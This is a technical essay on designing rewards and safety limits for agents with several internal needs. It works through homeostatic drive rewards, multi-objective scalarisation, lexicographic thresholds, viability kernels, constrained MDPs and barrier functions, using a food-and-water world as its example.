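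To study risk, they simulated an agent that could stay in either of two compartments. Both supplied the same amount of energy on average, just enough to replace what the agent used, but one supplied it less predictably. The agent came to prefer the predictable compartment because drive rises more steeply as deviation grows. For example, a guaranteed deviation of 5 gives a drive of 8.5, while an even chance of 0 or 10 gives an average drive of 10.8.

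Yoshida and colleagues add that the agents are averse to losses. If hunger starts at 10, an increase of 5 gives a reward of -15.4, while a decrease of 5 gives a reward of only 13.0. However, people often gamble to avoid a loss. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their formula doesn't explain why people treat risk differently for gains and losses.

Avoiding risk can also be a mistake. Suppose an animal needs 6 units of food to survive the night and can choose between a certain 5 units and an even chance of 0 or 10. The certain option kills it, while the gamble gives it a 50 per cent chance of survival. An agent that considered only the next change in drive would choose the certain meal. One with a high enough discount factor could learn to gamble, because its Q-values would include the future penalty for dying.

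Keramati and Gutkin also asked how an agent can learn that extreme states are dangerous if visiting them would be fatal. Their simulated agent had one viability variable, which started at 30 and had a set point of 0. Each action moved the variable up or down by one unit. At first the agent chose actions at random, so a long run of moves in the same direction was unlikely. Each move away from the set point gave the agent a negative reward and made it less likely to repeat that move from the same state.

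In a run of a million trials, the agent never went beyond 40. Among 100,000 agents that each ran for 1,500 trials, the largest deviation was 61. By comparison, an agent that moved at random for 1,500 trials would typically finish about 39 units from its start, and the most extreme of 100,000 would go far beyond that. Changing the exponents, the starting point or the discount factor did not remove the effect.

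No agent could die in these simulations. If the lethal limit had been 50, at least one of the 100,000 agents would have died while learning. The agents could also reverse any move immediately, whereas energy and water in the food-and-water world fall at every step, and an agent that has wandered too far can't step back. The simulations show that drive-based rewards pull an agent back towards its set point early in learning, which makes fatal mistakes rarer. They do not support the stronger claim that an agent will avoid lethal states without being told where they are.

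### Rewards based on taste

Hull's theory that reducing a need rewards an animal has trouble explaining two findings. Food delivered straight into the bloodstream, and sometimes into the stomach, does not reward an animal, although it reduces the need as much as eating does. Saccharin, which contains no energy, does reward animals. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain calculates the reward from an estimate of how the food will affect the need, based largely on its taste. The estimate is available at once, so the animal can learn without waiting hours for digestion.

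They applied this to a 1969 experiment by David McFarland, in which thirsty animals pecked a key for water. When the water went into the mouth, the animals pecked more and more, then stopped as they became satisfied. When it went directly into the stomach, they never developed a habit of pecking. The simulated agents did the same, learning to expect a benefit only if they tasted the water.

An agent that relies on an estimate will regulate itself badly if the estimate is wrong. Keramati and Gutkin simulated very palatable food by adding a bonus, T, to its reward. Agents that started 50 units below their energy set point ate past it and stayed above it. If drive is the square of the deviation and each portion supplies K units, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). A designer could cause the same kind of error by adding a small reward for an unrelated purpose, such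 as encouraging the agent to visit a charging station.

Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, compared the theory with data from rats that were short of sodium. Rats normally avoid very salty water but drink it eagerly when they lack sodium. In the original experiment, Fortin and Roitman gave the rats ten minutes with two bottles, one containing sodium chloride and the other either potassium chloride or lithium chloride. Lithium tastes like sodium to rats but does not relieve their shortage.

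Each simulated rat had a single viability variable, its sodium level. Every 15 seconds it chose one of the bottles or neither, and it received a small penalty for drinking. Duriez and colleagues adjusted six parameters, including the set point and learning rate, until potassium made up about a tenth of what the agents drank, as it had for the rats. The 14 agents offered sodium and potassium then drank mostly sodium, and the 15 offered sodium and lithium drank about equal amounts of each. Neither result is surprising, because the researchers had fitted the model to the first, and the second follows from their decision to give sodium and lithium the same taste.

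The comparison with dopamine is more informative because the model was not fitted to the dopamine data. Many neuroscientists think that brief bursts of dopamine signal *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the one it expected. In recordings from five rats, the first five infusions of sodium into the mouth produced more dopamine than the last five. The agents' prediction errors declined similarly. Lithium also produced a response in both rats and agents, but potassium did not.

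Duriez and colleagues scaled the model and the data to start at the same value, so they compared only relative changes. They found no significant difference, but with five or six rats in each comparison, they could have missed a fairly large one. Their prediction about rats offered only lithium would be a better test. The agents drank it at first but stopped within 25 minutes, as they learned that the taste no longer brought any benefit.

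An experiment with one need can't test how the drive function combines several needs. Yoshida and colleagues write that others have observed and modelled competition between needs, citing two studies of sodium and water balance. But Duriez and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to measure an animal's drive function from its behaviour, so the function's exponents remain assumptions.

### What the designer still has to choose

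The formula treats an excess and a shortage of the same size as equally bad. Few real variables behave like this. Keramati and Gutkin say that an overheated body cannot recover once it reaches 45°C, which is about eight degrees above normal for a person, but people have survived cooling by much more than that. A robot may urgently need to recharge when its battery is 20 per cent below its set point, while being 20 per cent above it may be no problem.

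A designer can correct this fairly easily by making drive rise more steeply on one side of the set point, since Yoshida and colleagues require only that drive be lowest at the set point and increase with distance from it. The equivalence proof still holds because it doesn't depend on the function's shape. The claims about priorities and risk do, so the designer would have to check them again.

Some physiologists raise a different objection to fixed set points. They argue that a body has no target for its weight, for example, and that weight settles wherever opposing processes balance. Keramati and Gutkin reply that such a system can be described mathematically as if it were minimising a drive, with the settling point as the set point. That is a fair defence of the formula as a description, but an engineer building a robot has to choose the set point before the system has settled.

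Fixed set points need not make behaviour rigid. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of an infection that raises the body's immune signals. Body temperature then rises above its set point, which helps to defeat the infection and return the immune signals to normal. An agent that minimises drive over a long period can accept such a fever because the temporary increase in one deviation reduces the total deviation later. It can do so only if it has learned how the two variables affect each other and its discount factor is high enough for the later benefit to count.

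The exponents are harder to justify. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution sets them, along with the set points, for each species. A designer has to choose them, and also the unit for measuring each need, which can matter as much. If the agent with a hunger of 10 and a thirst of 4 has its water measured in units half the size, its thirst becomes 8, although its body has not changed. The drink that earned 0.17 now earns 2.4. Any conversion between units of energy, water and temperature therefore contains a judgement about how much each need matters, and the proof that reward and regulation coincide holds whichever conversion the designer chooses.

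## Can one number express a trade-off between several needs?

A drive function fixes the trade-off between hunger and thirst before the agent starts learning. In *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, the agent instead receives a separate reward for each objective. These rewards form a list of numbers, or vector, such as (2, 0) for two units of food and no water. The designer can then see what different policies achieve before deciding how to combine the numbers.

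An agent's return is the sum of its reward vectors over time, discounted if necessary, so it is a vector with one total for each objective. A policy that yields 3 units of food and 4 of water is worse than one that yields 4 of each. But if one policy yields more food and another more water, the vectors alone don't determine which is better. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto-optimal policies make up the *Pareto front*.

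To choose among them, an agent needs a *utility function*, u, which turns each vector into a single number. This step is *scalarisation*, and the simplest way to do it is a weighted sum:

u = aF + bW

F and W are the amounts of food and water, and the weights a and b set how much a unit of each is worth. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that this method is popular because it turns the problem back into ordinary reinforcement learning, so the usual algorithms work. It also keeps the priority of food relative to water constant, because a unit of water is worth the same to a parched agent as to one that has plenty.

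### A policy that no weighted sum selects

Suppose an agent can make one trip before a long drought and will die unless it brings back some food and some water. It has three policies, which yield (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) units of food and water. All three are Pareto-optimal, but only the last keeps the agent alive.

No weighted sum selects the balanced policy, which yields (4, 4). If the weights a and b add up to 1, the policies that yield (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) score 10a, 10b and 4. At least one weight must be 0.5 or more, so at least one extreme policy scores 5 or more. Changing the weights only changes which extreme policy scores highest. On a graph, (4, 4) lies below the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), which passes through (5, 5). Weighted sums can select only policies on the outer edge of the possible outcomes, which Hayes and colleagues call the convex hull. Equal weights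 would select a balanced policy that yielded (6, 6), because it would lie outside the line.

Other utility functions do select (4, 4). The sum of the square roots of food and water is 4 for the balanced policy and about 3.16 for either extreme. The minimum of the two amounts is 4 for the balanced policy and 0 for the others.

### The average outcome and the outcome of one life

The agent could also toss a fair coin and follow the first policy on heads and the second on tails. On average it brings back (5, 5), which is more of both than (4, 4). But it never has 5 units of each, and it always dies of either thirst or hunger.

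Whether the coin toss looks good depends on when the agent applies its utility function. Let G be the return vector from one run, and let E stand for the average over all runs. There are two possible quantities to maximise:

utility of expected returns = u(E[G])

expected utility of returns = E[u(G)]

The utility of expected returns is the utility of the average amounts of food and water across runs. To get the expected utility of returns, we calculate the utility of each run and then take the average. The table shows both for the coin toss.

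| Utility function | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | (4, 4) | Coin toss: utility of expected returns | Coin toss: expected utility of returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights of 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Sum of square roots | 3.16 | 4 | 4.47 | 3.16 |
| Minimum | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

The two quantities are always equal for a weighted sum because a linear utility "commutes with the expectation" (*AETDICE*, 2026). They differ for the square roots and the minimum, where only the expected utility of returns ranks (4, 4) above the coin toss.

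Neither is wrong in general. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early arrivals make up for late ones, so the average matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, the commuter has to be on time every day. Similarly, a colony that pooled its stores could send half its members for food and half for water, and each would end up with (5, 5). A single agent with lethal limits can't combine the food from one outcome of its coin toss with the water from the other, so it should maximise expected utility.

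This also limits a standard remedy for the failure of weighted sums. Hayes and colleagues note that if policies may be random, mixing the policies that weighted sums select is enough to build the whole Pareto front. The coin toss is such a mixture. The remedy works for averages, but it doesn't help an agent that has to survive every run.

Some harms depend on more than one timescale. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a poison, which can injure someone in one large dose or through small doses that build up. In the paper's model, an employer assigns three employees to three tasks each day for 30 days. An employee's daily dose is the toxicity of the task (70, 25 or 10) multiplied by 1 minus the employee's skill (0.75, 0.6 or 0.2), with some random variation. Each employee's utility falls along an S-shaped curve as the dose rises, most steeply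 at a dose of 25 in one day or 400 in a month.

Judged by daily doses, the most skilled employee should always do the most toxic task, which gives the three employees doses of 17.5, 10 and 8. After 30 days, the most skilled employee has received 525. Mertens and colleagues expect long-term exposure to require sharing the doses as evenly as possible, but their formula does not produce this result. Ignoring random variation, monthly utility is highest when the *least* skilled employee does the most toxic task every day and receives 1,680. The utility curve is almost flat at that dose, so more poison barely lowers the total, and the other two employees stay safe. An agent with a utility function of this shape would abandon one need to protect the others.

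### Why the agent needs a record of what it already has

A non-linear utility function makes learning harder. Q-learning relies on the value of a whole run being the value of the rewards so far plus the value of the rewards to come, which isn't true with a square-root utility. An agent that has collected 9 units of food gains √16 − √9 = 1 from another 7, while an agent that has collected nothing gains √7, or about 2.65. Two agents in the same place with the same prospects may therefore need to act differently if they have collected different amounts. Mertens and colleagues use the usual solution, which is to add the rewards received so far to the state.

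The information an agent must track depends on its objective. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) covers problems in which one objective is to keep the largest single cost low, so the state has to include the highest cost so far. A robot limiting its peak motor temperature would likewise have to track the highest temperature so far, because only a new peak would worsen its result.

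An agent that can sense its own stores already has much of this record, and this allows it to use an ordinary scalar reward. Suppose the reward at each step is the change in utility, just as the homeostatic reward is the reduction in drive:

r = u(stores after) − u(stores before)

Without discounting, the total reward depends only on the initial and final stores, so an agent that maximises its expected total reward also maximises its expected utility. If the agent starts with nothing and u is the sum of square roots, the balanced policy earns 4, while the extreme policies and the coin toss each earn about 3.16.

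Drive is a non-linear scalarisation. With set points of 10, n = 4 and m = 3, stores of (4, 4) give a drive of 13.7, while either extreme gives 21.5. One number can therefore express the trade-off, as long as it isn't a weighted sum of the amounts and the agent's state includes its stores.

### Concave utilities and the minimum rule

The square root is a *concave* function, meaning that it rises more slowly as its input grows. If utility is a sum of concave functions, one per need, each need has a higher priority when it is less well met. With square roots, a small amount of extra food is worth about three times as much to an agent with 1 unit as to one with 9.

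The priority is still finite, so a large enough surplus of food can outweigh a complete lack of water. A policy that yields (17, 0) scores 4.12 and beats (4, 4). Logarithms prevent this, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. But then any policy with some chance of emptying a store has an expected utility of minus infinity. If every policy carries some risk of death, the rule gives the same score to a 1 per cent risk and a 99 per cent risk.

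Al-Husaini and Rolf, in *Getting Priorities Right*, use an exponential utility function, which stays finite:

u = −e^−(V₁ − c₁) − e^−(V₂ − c₂) − …

V₁ is the expected return for the first objective, and c₁ is an offset the designer chooses. With no offsets, (4, 4) scores −0.04, and no amount of food without water can score above −1. A positive offset raises an objective's priority. An offset of 5 multiplies that objective's term by e⁵, or about 148, so other objectives have little effect on the score until its return has risen by about 5.

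They tested this on agents that had to maintain their energy and health while earning a curiosity reward for visiting unfamiliar places. The agents lived in two grid worlds and learned for 100,000 steps in each of ten runs. With a weighted sum, the agents explored at the expense of their other needs. In the smaller world, their total energy reward was significantly negative 96.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1.7 per cent under the exponential rule. In the larger world, the corresponding figures for health were 57.5 and 2.2 per cent.

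The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the shape of the function. Al-Husaini and Rolf gave energy and health an offset of 5 and curiosity none, but they describe no matching increase in the linear weights for energy and health. The agents also couldn't die when a total became negative. Because the formula applies utility to expected returns, it would give the coin toss the same value as always bringing back (5, 5).

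The minimum rule gives all the priority to the worst-met need. Its close relative, the Chebyshev rule, compares each amount with a target and chooses the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest:

minimise the larger of a(10 − F) and b(10 − W)

The targets here are 10 units of each, and the designer can use the weights to make one shortfall matter more than another. With equal weights of 1, the largest shortfall is 6 for (4, 4) and 10 for either extreme, so the rule selects the balanced policy.

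Both rules ignore every need except the worst. The minimum is 4 for (4, 4) and also for (4, 100), so an agent that can't find more food has no reason to collect water it will need later. The priority also switches completely from one need to the other when the two are equal. An agent that always serves the currently worse need will dither between them, as it would under Sibly and McFarland's rule.

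Smooth versions of these rules avoid the sudden switch, but they have not always worked well with current learning methods. In one test in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated running robot trained with a smooth Chebyshev rule scored nearly a fifth lower on both performance measures than one trained with weighted sums. This result is weak evidence about balancing needs, because the published formula has the wrong signs for use with rewards, so maximising it favours the best objective rather than the worst.

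*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more general problem. Several non-linear rules performed worse than a weighted sum when combined with PPO, a common learning method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The non-linear rules violated assumptions that this limit depends on. One of them weighted each objective in inverse proportion to how far its return was above a worst value. If that worst value were a lethal limit, the rule would give more priority to needs closer to it, as a good regulator should. The failure therefore seems to lie in the learning method rather than in such priorities.

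### Strict orders and thresholds

A *lexicographic* order ranks outcomes by the most important need and considers the next need only to break a tie, so the first need has unlimited priority. If food comes first, an agent prefers (10, 0) to (9.9, 10), although the first outcome kills it. When quantities vary continuously, exact ties almost never happen, so the second need has practically no influence.

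No single number can represent this order if food and water can take any value. For each amount of food, the number would have to rise across a range of values as water rose from 0 to 1, and the ranges for different amounts of food could not overlap. Each range would then contain a fraction that no other range contained, which is impossible because there are more possible amounts of food than fractions. A single number can represent the order if each store has a limited number of levels. In the food-and-water world, where each store has 11 levels, 11 × energy + water ranks all the living states lexicographically, with energy first.

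A more practical version adds a threshold, above which more of the first need no longer counts. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) defines this order. An agent first compares min(F, τ), where F is the amount of food and τ (tau) is its threshold, and compares water only if those values are equal. If outcomes are written as (food, water) and the threshold is 4, then (10, 0) and (4, 4) tie on food, so the agent chooses (4, 4) for its water. With a threshold of 4.1, it chooses (10, 0). Food has unlimited priority just below the threshold and none just above it, so a small error in the threshold or in the agent's estimate of food can reverse its choice.

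A designer can also set the threshold as a permitted loss relative to the best possible result. Tercan and Prabhu compare "I need to get there in 30 minutes" with accepting a journey 20 per cent slower than the fastest. A relative threshold can always be met, but the result it permits gets worse as the best available option gets worse. If the need has a lethal limit, the agent could meet the threshold and still die.

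Q-learning with thresholds can fail even when the thresholds are sensible. Tercan and Prabhu show this in a small maze where the first objective is to reach a goal, which gives that objective's only reward, and the second is to avoid bad squares. With discounting, every action except the last step to the goal has a value below the threshold, so the agent considers only the first objective and walks straight over the bad squares. Without discounting, every action that leaves the goal reachable has the full value, so the agent can keep avoiding the bad squares without ever reaching the goal.

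Tercan and Prabhu solve this by adjusting the policy directly. For each objective, the agent calculates a *gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the policy would improve that objective fastest. Suppose the gradient is (1, 0) for food and (−1, 1) for water. Following the water gradient would make food worse, so the agent removes the conflicting part and moves in the direction (0, 1). Real updates are not infinitely small, so they also add a safety margin, which tilts the direction slightly towards improving food.

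In the type of maze where threshold Q-learning fails, four of their ten training runs produced policies that succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time. In a maze with a different pair of objectives, seven of ten did. They also tested the method on a task in which an agent had to find a fruit with the right mixture of six nutrients at the end of a branching path. Threshold Q-learning failed, as did removing conflicts without a safety margin. Their method succeeded with a suitable margin, but they used only three random starting points.

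Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, developed a related method and tested it on an agent moving around a two-dimensional map. The agent's priorities, in order, were to stay on the map, avoid an obstacle, reach one goal and reach a second. In the simplest map, the new method completed all the tasks, while two earlier methods scored higher on the goal but did not learn to avoid the obstacle. In a map with two goals, reversing their order of priority changed which one the agent favoured.

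The method worked partly because it regularly trained the agent on only the most important objectives, which kept the agent from settling early into a habit of pursuing a goal and ignoring the obstacle. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only a fixed order of priorities. An agent that needs food and water would require an order that changes as it eats and drinks.

A badly designed threshold can even reward an agent for doing worse. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to propose scientific ideas, using what it calls a lexicographic reward, which is intended to put primary criteria ahead of secondary ones. An idea gets one point for each of the five primary and four secondary criteria it meets. According to the published formula, the secondary points stop counting once an idea meets at least four primary criteria. An idea that meets three primary criteria and all the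 secondary ones therefore earns 7, but if it improves to meet a fourth primary criterion, it earns only 4.

### Weights that change with internal state

A designer can keep the simplicity of a weighted sum and let the weights depend on the agent's stores:

r = a(stores) × change in food + b(stores) × change in water

The designer can then make the priority follow any pattern. If each weight equals the current deficit, the agent makes the same immediate choices as one that follows Sibly and McFarland's rule. It may still pick an extreme option, such as a trip that brings back only food. But once it has eaten, water has the higher weight, so over several trips it meets both needs. This works only if its stores last from one trip to the next.

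Weights that depend on the agent's state can create a loophole. Suppose food counts half as much when the agent is thirsty. A thirsty agent that becomes 4 units hungrier loses only 2 points. If it then drinks, food counts fully again, and it gains 4 points by eating the missing 4 units. When it becomes thirsty again, it loses the points it gained by drinking. It is now back in its original state with 2 extra points, and it can repeat the cycle for as long as it lives. Without discounting, a reward based on changes in drive has no such loophole, because its gains and losses cancel whenever the agent returns to the same state.

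Another approach is to learn several policies in advance, each for a different set of weights, and switch between them as the agent's needs change. Hayes and colleagues recommend this when a user's preferences may change, because the agent can adapt at once instead of learning again. Internal needs are harder to handle this way because each policy is optimal only if its weights stay the same, and the agent's own actions change them. Drinking, for example, makes it less thirsty. An agent that switches policies without anticipating such changes could set off for distant water, then turn back for food before reaching it.

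### Is a scalar reward enough?

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that maximising a scalar reward could account for all the abilities associated with intelligence. They wrote that one number could represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as attitudes to risk. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied that scalar reward couldn't account for all of natural or artificial intelligence.

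Their reply rests partly on the limits of weighted sums and on the fact that no scalar can represent some lexicographic orders. Both points are correct, but the first doesn't apply to every scalar reward, and a lexicographic order describes most needs poorly. If food and water matter because they affect an animal's chance of survival, then some gain in one is always worth a small enough loss of the other.

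Vamplew and colleagues also use biology to argue against a single objective. Even if the brain has a common currency, the exchange rate between that currency and the animal's needs changes with hunger and thirst. But this change rules out only a reward that ignores the animal's internal state. If the state includes hunger and thirst, a scalar reward can reflect the changing rate, as the homeostatic reward does.

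Silver and his co-authors are therefore right that one number can express a wide range of trade-offs, but a scalar reward given during a single run can't represent every goal. For example, it can't make choosing between two policies by coin toss strictly better than following either one, whereas the minimum rule can when applied to average returns. This limit matters for a colony or a fleet of robots that share resources, but not for an agent that has to survive alone.

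The stronger arguments for vector rewards concern learning and design. Hayes and colleagues describe a robot that breaks a vase. With only a scalar value function, it can report that swerving would have reduced the value by 3.451, which explains very little. With a separate value for each objective, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the risk of hitting the dog by half a percentage point. Its owner could then judge whether the robot had estimated the risk wrongly or given it too much weight.

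Separate rewards also help an agent when its priorities change. Vamplew and colleagues point out that an agent can learn about every objective at once, including those that currently have little weight. A hungry agent that did this could keep a record of which actions lead to water. Keramati and Gutkin's agent had no such record in its stored Q-values.

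## When should a need be a limit rather than a term in the reward?

Most rewards let needs trade off against each other, so enough food can make up for some loss of water. Nothing can make up for crossing a lethal limit, because the agent dies. A designer can instead treat the limit as a constraint and let the agent maximise reward only among the policies that respect it. To do this, the agent has to know which actions will still let it stay within the limit many steps later.

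### Finding the states that are still safe

The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed viability theory to study systems that must stay within limits. Its central object is the viability kernel, the set of states from which the agent can survive indefinitely. If there are finitely many states and each action has a certain result, the kernel can be found by elimination. Start with every state within the limits, and remove each one from which every action leads outside the set. This may leave other states with no safe successor, so remove those too, and continue until a round removes nothing:

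K₀ = all states within the limits

Kₖ₊₁ = the states in Kₖ from which some action leads to a state in Kₖ

The set Kₖ contains the states from which the agent can survive at least k more steps. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, these shrinking sets also converge to the kernel when the states are continuous and the results of actions are uncertain.

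Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019) give a small example in *A Learnable Safety Measure*. A hovering spaceship has five possible states, numbered 1 to 5, and state 5 is a crash. At each step it can fire its thrusters at one of two levels or let itself fall. Gravity is stronger near the ground, and in state 4 even full thrust can't prevent a crash. The first round therefore removes state 4, although the ship has not crashed yet. States 1, 2 and 3 form the kernel. In state 3, only one of the three actions keeps the ship safe, and the ship can never climb back to state 1 or 2.

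The same procedure works for the food-and-water world, where food and water are d = 4 steps apart and each store holds C = 10 units. The refilling rule leaves 385 possible living states. The first round removes the 65 in which a store is at zero, because the agent will die on the next step whatever it does. After seven rounds there is nothing left to remove. The kernel contains 215 states, so in the other 170 the agent is alive but can't avoid eventually dying.

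### The food-and-water world solved

This world is simple enough to solve without a computer. Suppose the agent is x steps from the food. If it goes to the food first, it needs at least x units of energy to get there, and enough water for the whole journey to the food and then to the water, which is x + d. If it goes to the water first, it needs at least d − x units of water, and its energy has to last for d − x steps to the water and d steps back to the food, which is 2d − x. After that it has to keep travelling between the two, and each round trip takes 2d steps. A state is therefore viable only if C is at least 2d and one of these conditions holds:

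food first: energy ≥ x and water ≥ x + d

water first: water ≥ d − x and energy ≥ 2d − x

If C were 7, the kernel would be empty, and every agent in this world would die whatever it did. With C = 10, the outcome depends on the agent's state. The table shows what happens to an agent one step from the food.

| Energy | Water | Food first | Water first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | survives | survives |
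| 7 | 4 | dies of thirst | survives |
| 6 | 5 | survives | dies of hunger |
| 2 | 4 | dies of thirst | dies of hunger |

An agent with 2 units of energy and 4 of water is already doomed. It can eat at the next step, but it will then be four steps from the water with only 3 units of water left. If it heads for the water first, it will run out of energy on the way.

The agent with 6 units of energy and 5 of water is missing 4 units of energy and 5 of water. If it always fills the larger deficit first, it walks three steps to the water, arrives with 3 units of energy, and dies on the four-step walk back to the food. If it eats first, it reaches the water with its water store empty, refills it, and can then survive indefinitely.

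With the same stores, an agent three steps from the food should drink first, because the water is only one step away and its energy will last until it gets back to the food. Urgency therefore depends on the route as well as on the size of each deficit. For either order, the agent's margin is the smaller of its spare energy and spare water, measured as the number of steps it could stand still before that order became fatal. The agent with 6 units of energy and 5 of water has a margin of zero if it eats first, so it has to start moving at once.

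Sibly and McFarland's rule compares deficits and rates of intake but doesn't account for this margin. A reinforcement learner's Q-values can account for it because they include the consequences of the whole journey, but only if the agent has already learned them accurately for that combination of place and stores.

### Limits on average cost

Many researchers who want a learning agent to respect limits use a *constrained Markov decision process*, in which the agent receives a cost as well as a reward at each step. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward R among those whose expected total cost K is at most a budget b. For example, the cost might be 1 whenever the agent's water is below 2 units and 0 otherwise. Each need can have its own cost and budget.

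The usual way to solve such a problem is with a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ (lambda), which turns it back into an ordinary one. The agent maximises

R − λ(K − b)

while a second learning rule adjusts the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(K − b))

Here η (eta) is a small step size. If the agent goes over budget, λ rises, and further violations reduce its reward by more. If it stays under budget, λ falls, possibly to zero. The multiplier is therefore a learned weight on the need, and the designer has to choose only the budget. But this weight is the same in every state, so a thirsty agent prioritizes water more only because it expects larger penalties if it doesn't drink.

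The constraint applies to the average over all runs, so it can permit some deaths. A policy that kills one agent in a hundred satisfies a limit of 1 per cent. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) describe an agent that can either stay safe for no reward or take a fatal action for a reward of 1. Its discount factor is 0.1, and its discounted risk of failure may not exceed 0.01. The best policy under this limit is to take the fatal action with probability 0.1.

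That calculation counts the choice only once. If the agent faced the same choice at every step, it would have to lower the probability to about 9 per cent to stay within the limit. It would still be certain to die eventually, but the limit allows this because discounting makes later deaths count for almost nothing.

No fixed penalty for failure reliably produces the intended behaviour in this example. If the penalty is below 10, the agent does best to take the fatal action every time, and if it is above 10, the agent should never take it. At exactly 10, every probability of taking it scores the same, including a probability of 1. Massiani and colleagues conclude that penalties are a poor way to enforce a limit that allows some risk. But if the permitted risk is zero, the agent only has to stay in the viability kernel, where it faces an ordinary Markov decision process with a restricted choice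 of actions.

### Barrier functions and safety filters

An engineer can also check each action as the agent takes it. A *control barrier function*, h, is a function of the state that is zero or more throughout a chosen safe set, with some action always available to keep it from falling below zero. A common rule for a system that moves continuously is

rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

where k is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h is large and the agent may approach the boundary quickly. As h gets smaller, the agent has to approach more slowly, and at the boundary it may not approach at all.

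In the food-and-water world, an agent that needed only energy could use h = energy − x, where x is its distance from the food. Walking towards the food leaves h unchanged because both numbers fall by 1. Standing still lowers h by 1, and walking away lowers it by 2. As long as h stays at or above zero, the agent can get back to the food. The corresponding function for water is water − (d − x).

Each of these two functions is correct for its own need, but together they don't show that the agent can meet both. The doomed agent with 2 units of energy and 4 of water, one step from the food, scores 1 on both. It has enough energy to reach the food and enough water to reach the water, but neither function checks whether the other store will last. A designer who wrote a separate barrier for each need would therefore consider this agent safe. A joint barrier would compute the margin for each order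 of visits and take the larger, which for this agent is −1.

A *safety filter* applies such a check to a policy that may know nothing about the limits. It lets a proposed action through if the action is safe and otherwise replaces it, usually with the nearest safe action. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, write this as

minimise the distance between a and the proposed action, subject to w · a ≥ b

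Here a is the action the agent finally takes, and w and b define a state-dependent boundary between safe and unsafe actions. The same filter can protect an agent while it learns many different tasks. But if the filter keeps correcting a policy's mistakes, the policy may never learn to avoid them, so Eisele and colleagues also subtract the size of each correction from the reward.

Massiani and colleagues point out that barrier functions are hard to design. Engineers often pick a smaller safe set than they need to, but not every smaller set works, because the agent may have no way of staying inside it. Requiring the agent in the food-and-water world to keep both stores above 5 at all times would create this problem.

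### When limits conflict

Designers often set limits well inside the lethal ones, so that an agent has some warning before it dies. Suppose an agent has a lethal limit of 0 for both energy and water, and must keep at least 2 units of each in reserve. It is one step from the food, with 8 units of energy and 6 of water. It will reach the water with 1 unit of water left if it eats first, or return to the food with 1 unit of energy left if it drinks first. It survives either way, but it has to break one of its reserve limits by 1 unit.

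No action satisfies both limits, so a filter that insists on both has no answer. The usual remedy is to give each limit a *slack variable*, the amount by which the agent may break it, and to minimise a weighted sum:

a × (energy below reserve) + b × (water below reserve)

The weights a and b set how much of one reserve the agent will give up to preserve the other. A designer who wants the agent to give up one limit completely before relaxing the other can use a lexicographic order instead. In a robot, the battery reserve may exist only to slow wear, while the temperature limit protects a motor from burning out, so it would make sense to relax the battery limit first. The order can also depend on the damage already done, since draining a worn battery may do more harm than draining a new one.

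The lethal limits themselves can't be relaxed in this way. A doomed agent can choose only when and how it fails. The agent with 2 units of energy and 4 of water dies on the fifth step if it eats first, but on the third if it heads straight for water. If someone might come to refill its stores, those two extra steps could save it.

A need should be a limit if crossing that limit causes damage that no later gain can repair and if the agent can usually avoid crossing it. A term in the reward is more suitable if the agent merely does better when it has more of a resource. Energy may require both, with a hard limit near empty and a milder preference for more energy above it. An agent with limits still needs priorities to trade one need against another within the limits, and to decide what to do when it can't satisfy every limit at once.

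### When a large penalty can replace a limit

Penalising failure is much easier than computing a viability kernel, and ordinary learning methods can handle the penalised reward. Engineers had long guessed how large the penalty should be. Massiani and colleagues prove that a finite threshold exists if actions have deterministic results and there is an upper bound on how long an agent can last once failure is unavoidable. With any penalty above that threshold, every optimal policy stays in the kernel and earns as much reward as a policy can earn there.

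A simplified version of their formula shows what determines the size of the penalty. Suppose each step earns between 0 and R, and a doomed agent can last for at most T steps. A penalty is large enough if it exceeds

p = [R(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + R/γ] / γᵀ

The bracketed term is an upper bound on what an agent could gain by entering a doomed state and staying alive as long as possible. Dividing by γᵀ compensates for discounting, because the penalty may arrive T steps later.

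In the food-and-water world, a doomed agent lasts for seven steps at most. If each step can earn up to 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, any penalty above 14.2 is enough. If γ is 0.5, the formula gives 511 instead, because the agent puts much less weight on a penalty that may be seven steps away.

Penalties are therefore harder to use for hunger and thirst than for falls. A robot that has lost its balance hits the ground almost at once, while one that has driven too far from its charger may continue for hours before it stops. Massiani and colleagues suggest penalising the agent earlier. If the designer could penalise it for entering a doomed state, a penalty just above 2.1 would be enough with γ = 0.9, and just above 3 with γ = 0.5. But the designer would first have to know where the kernel is.

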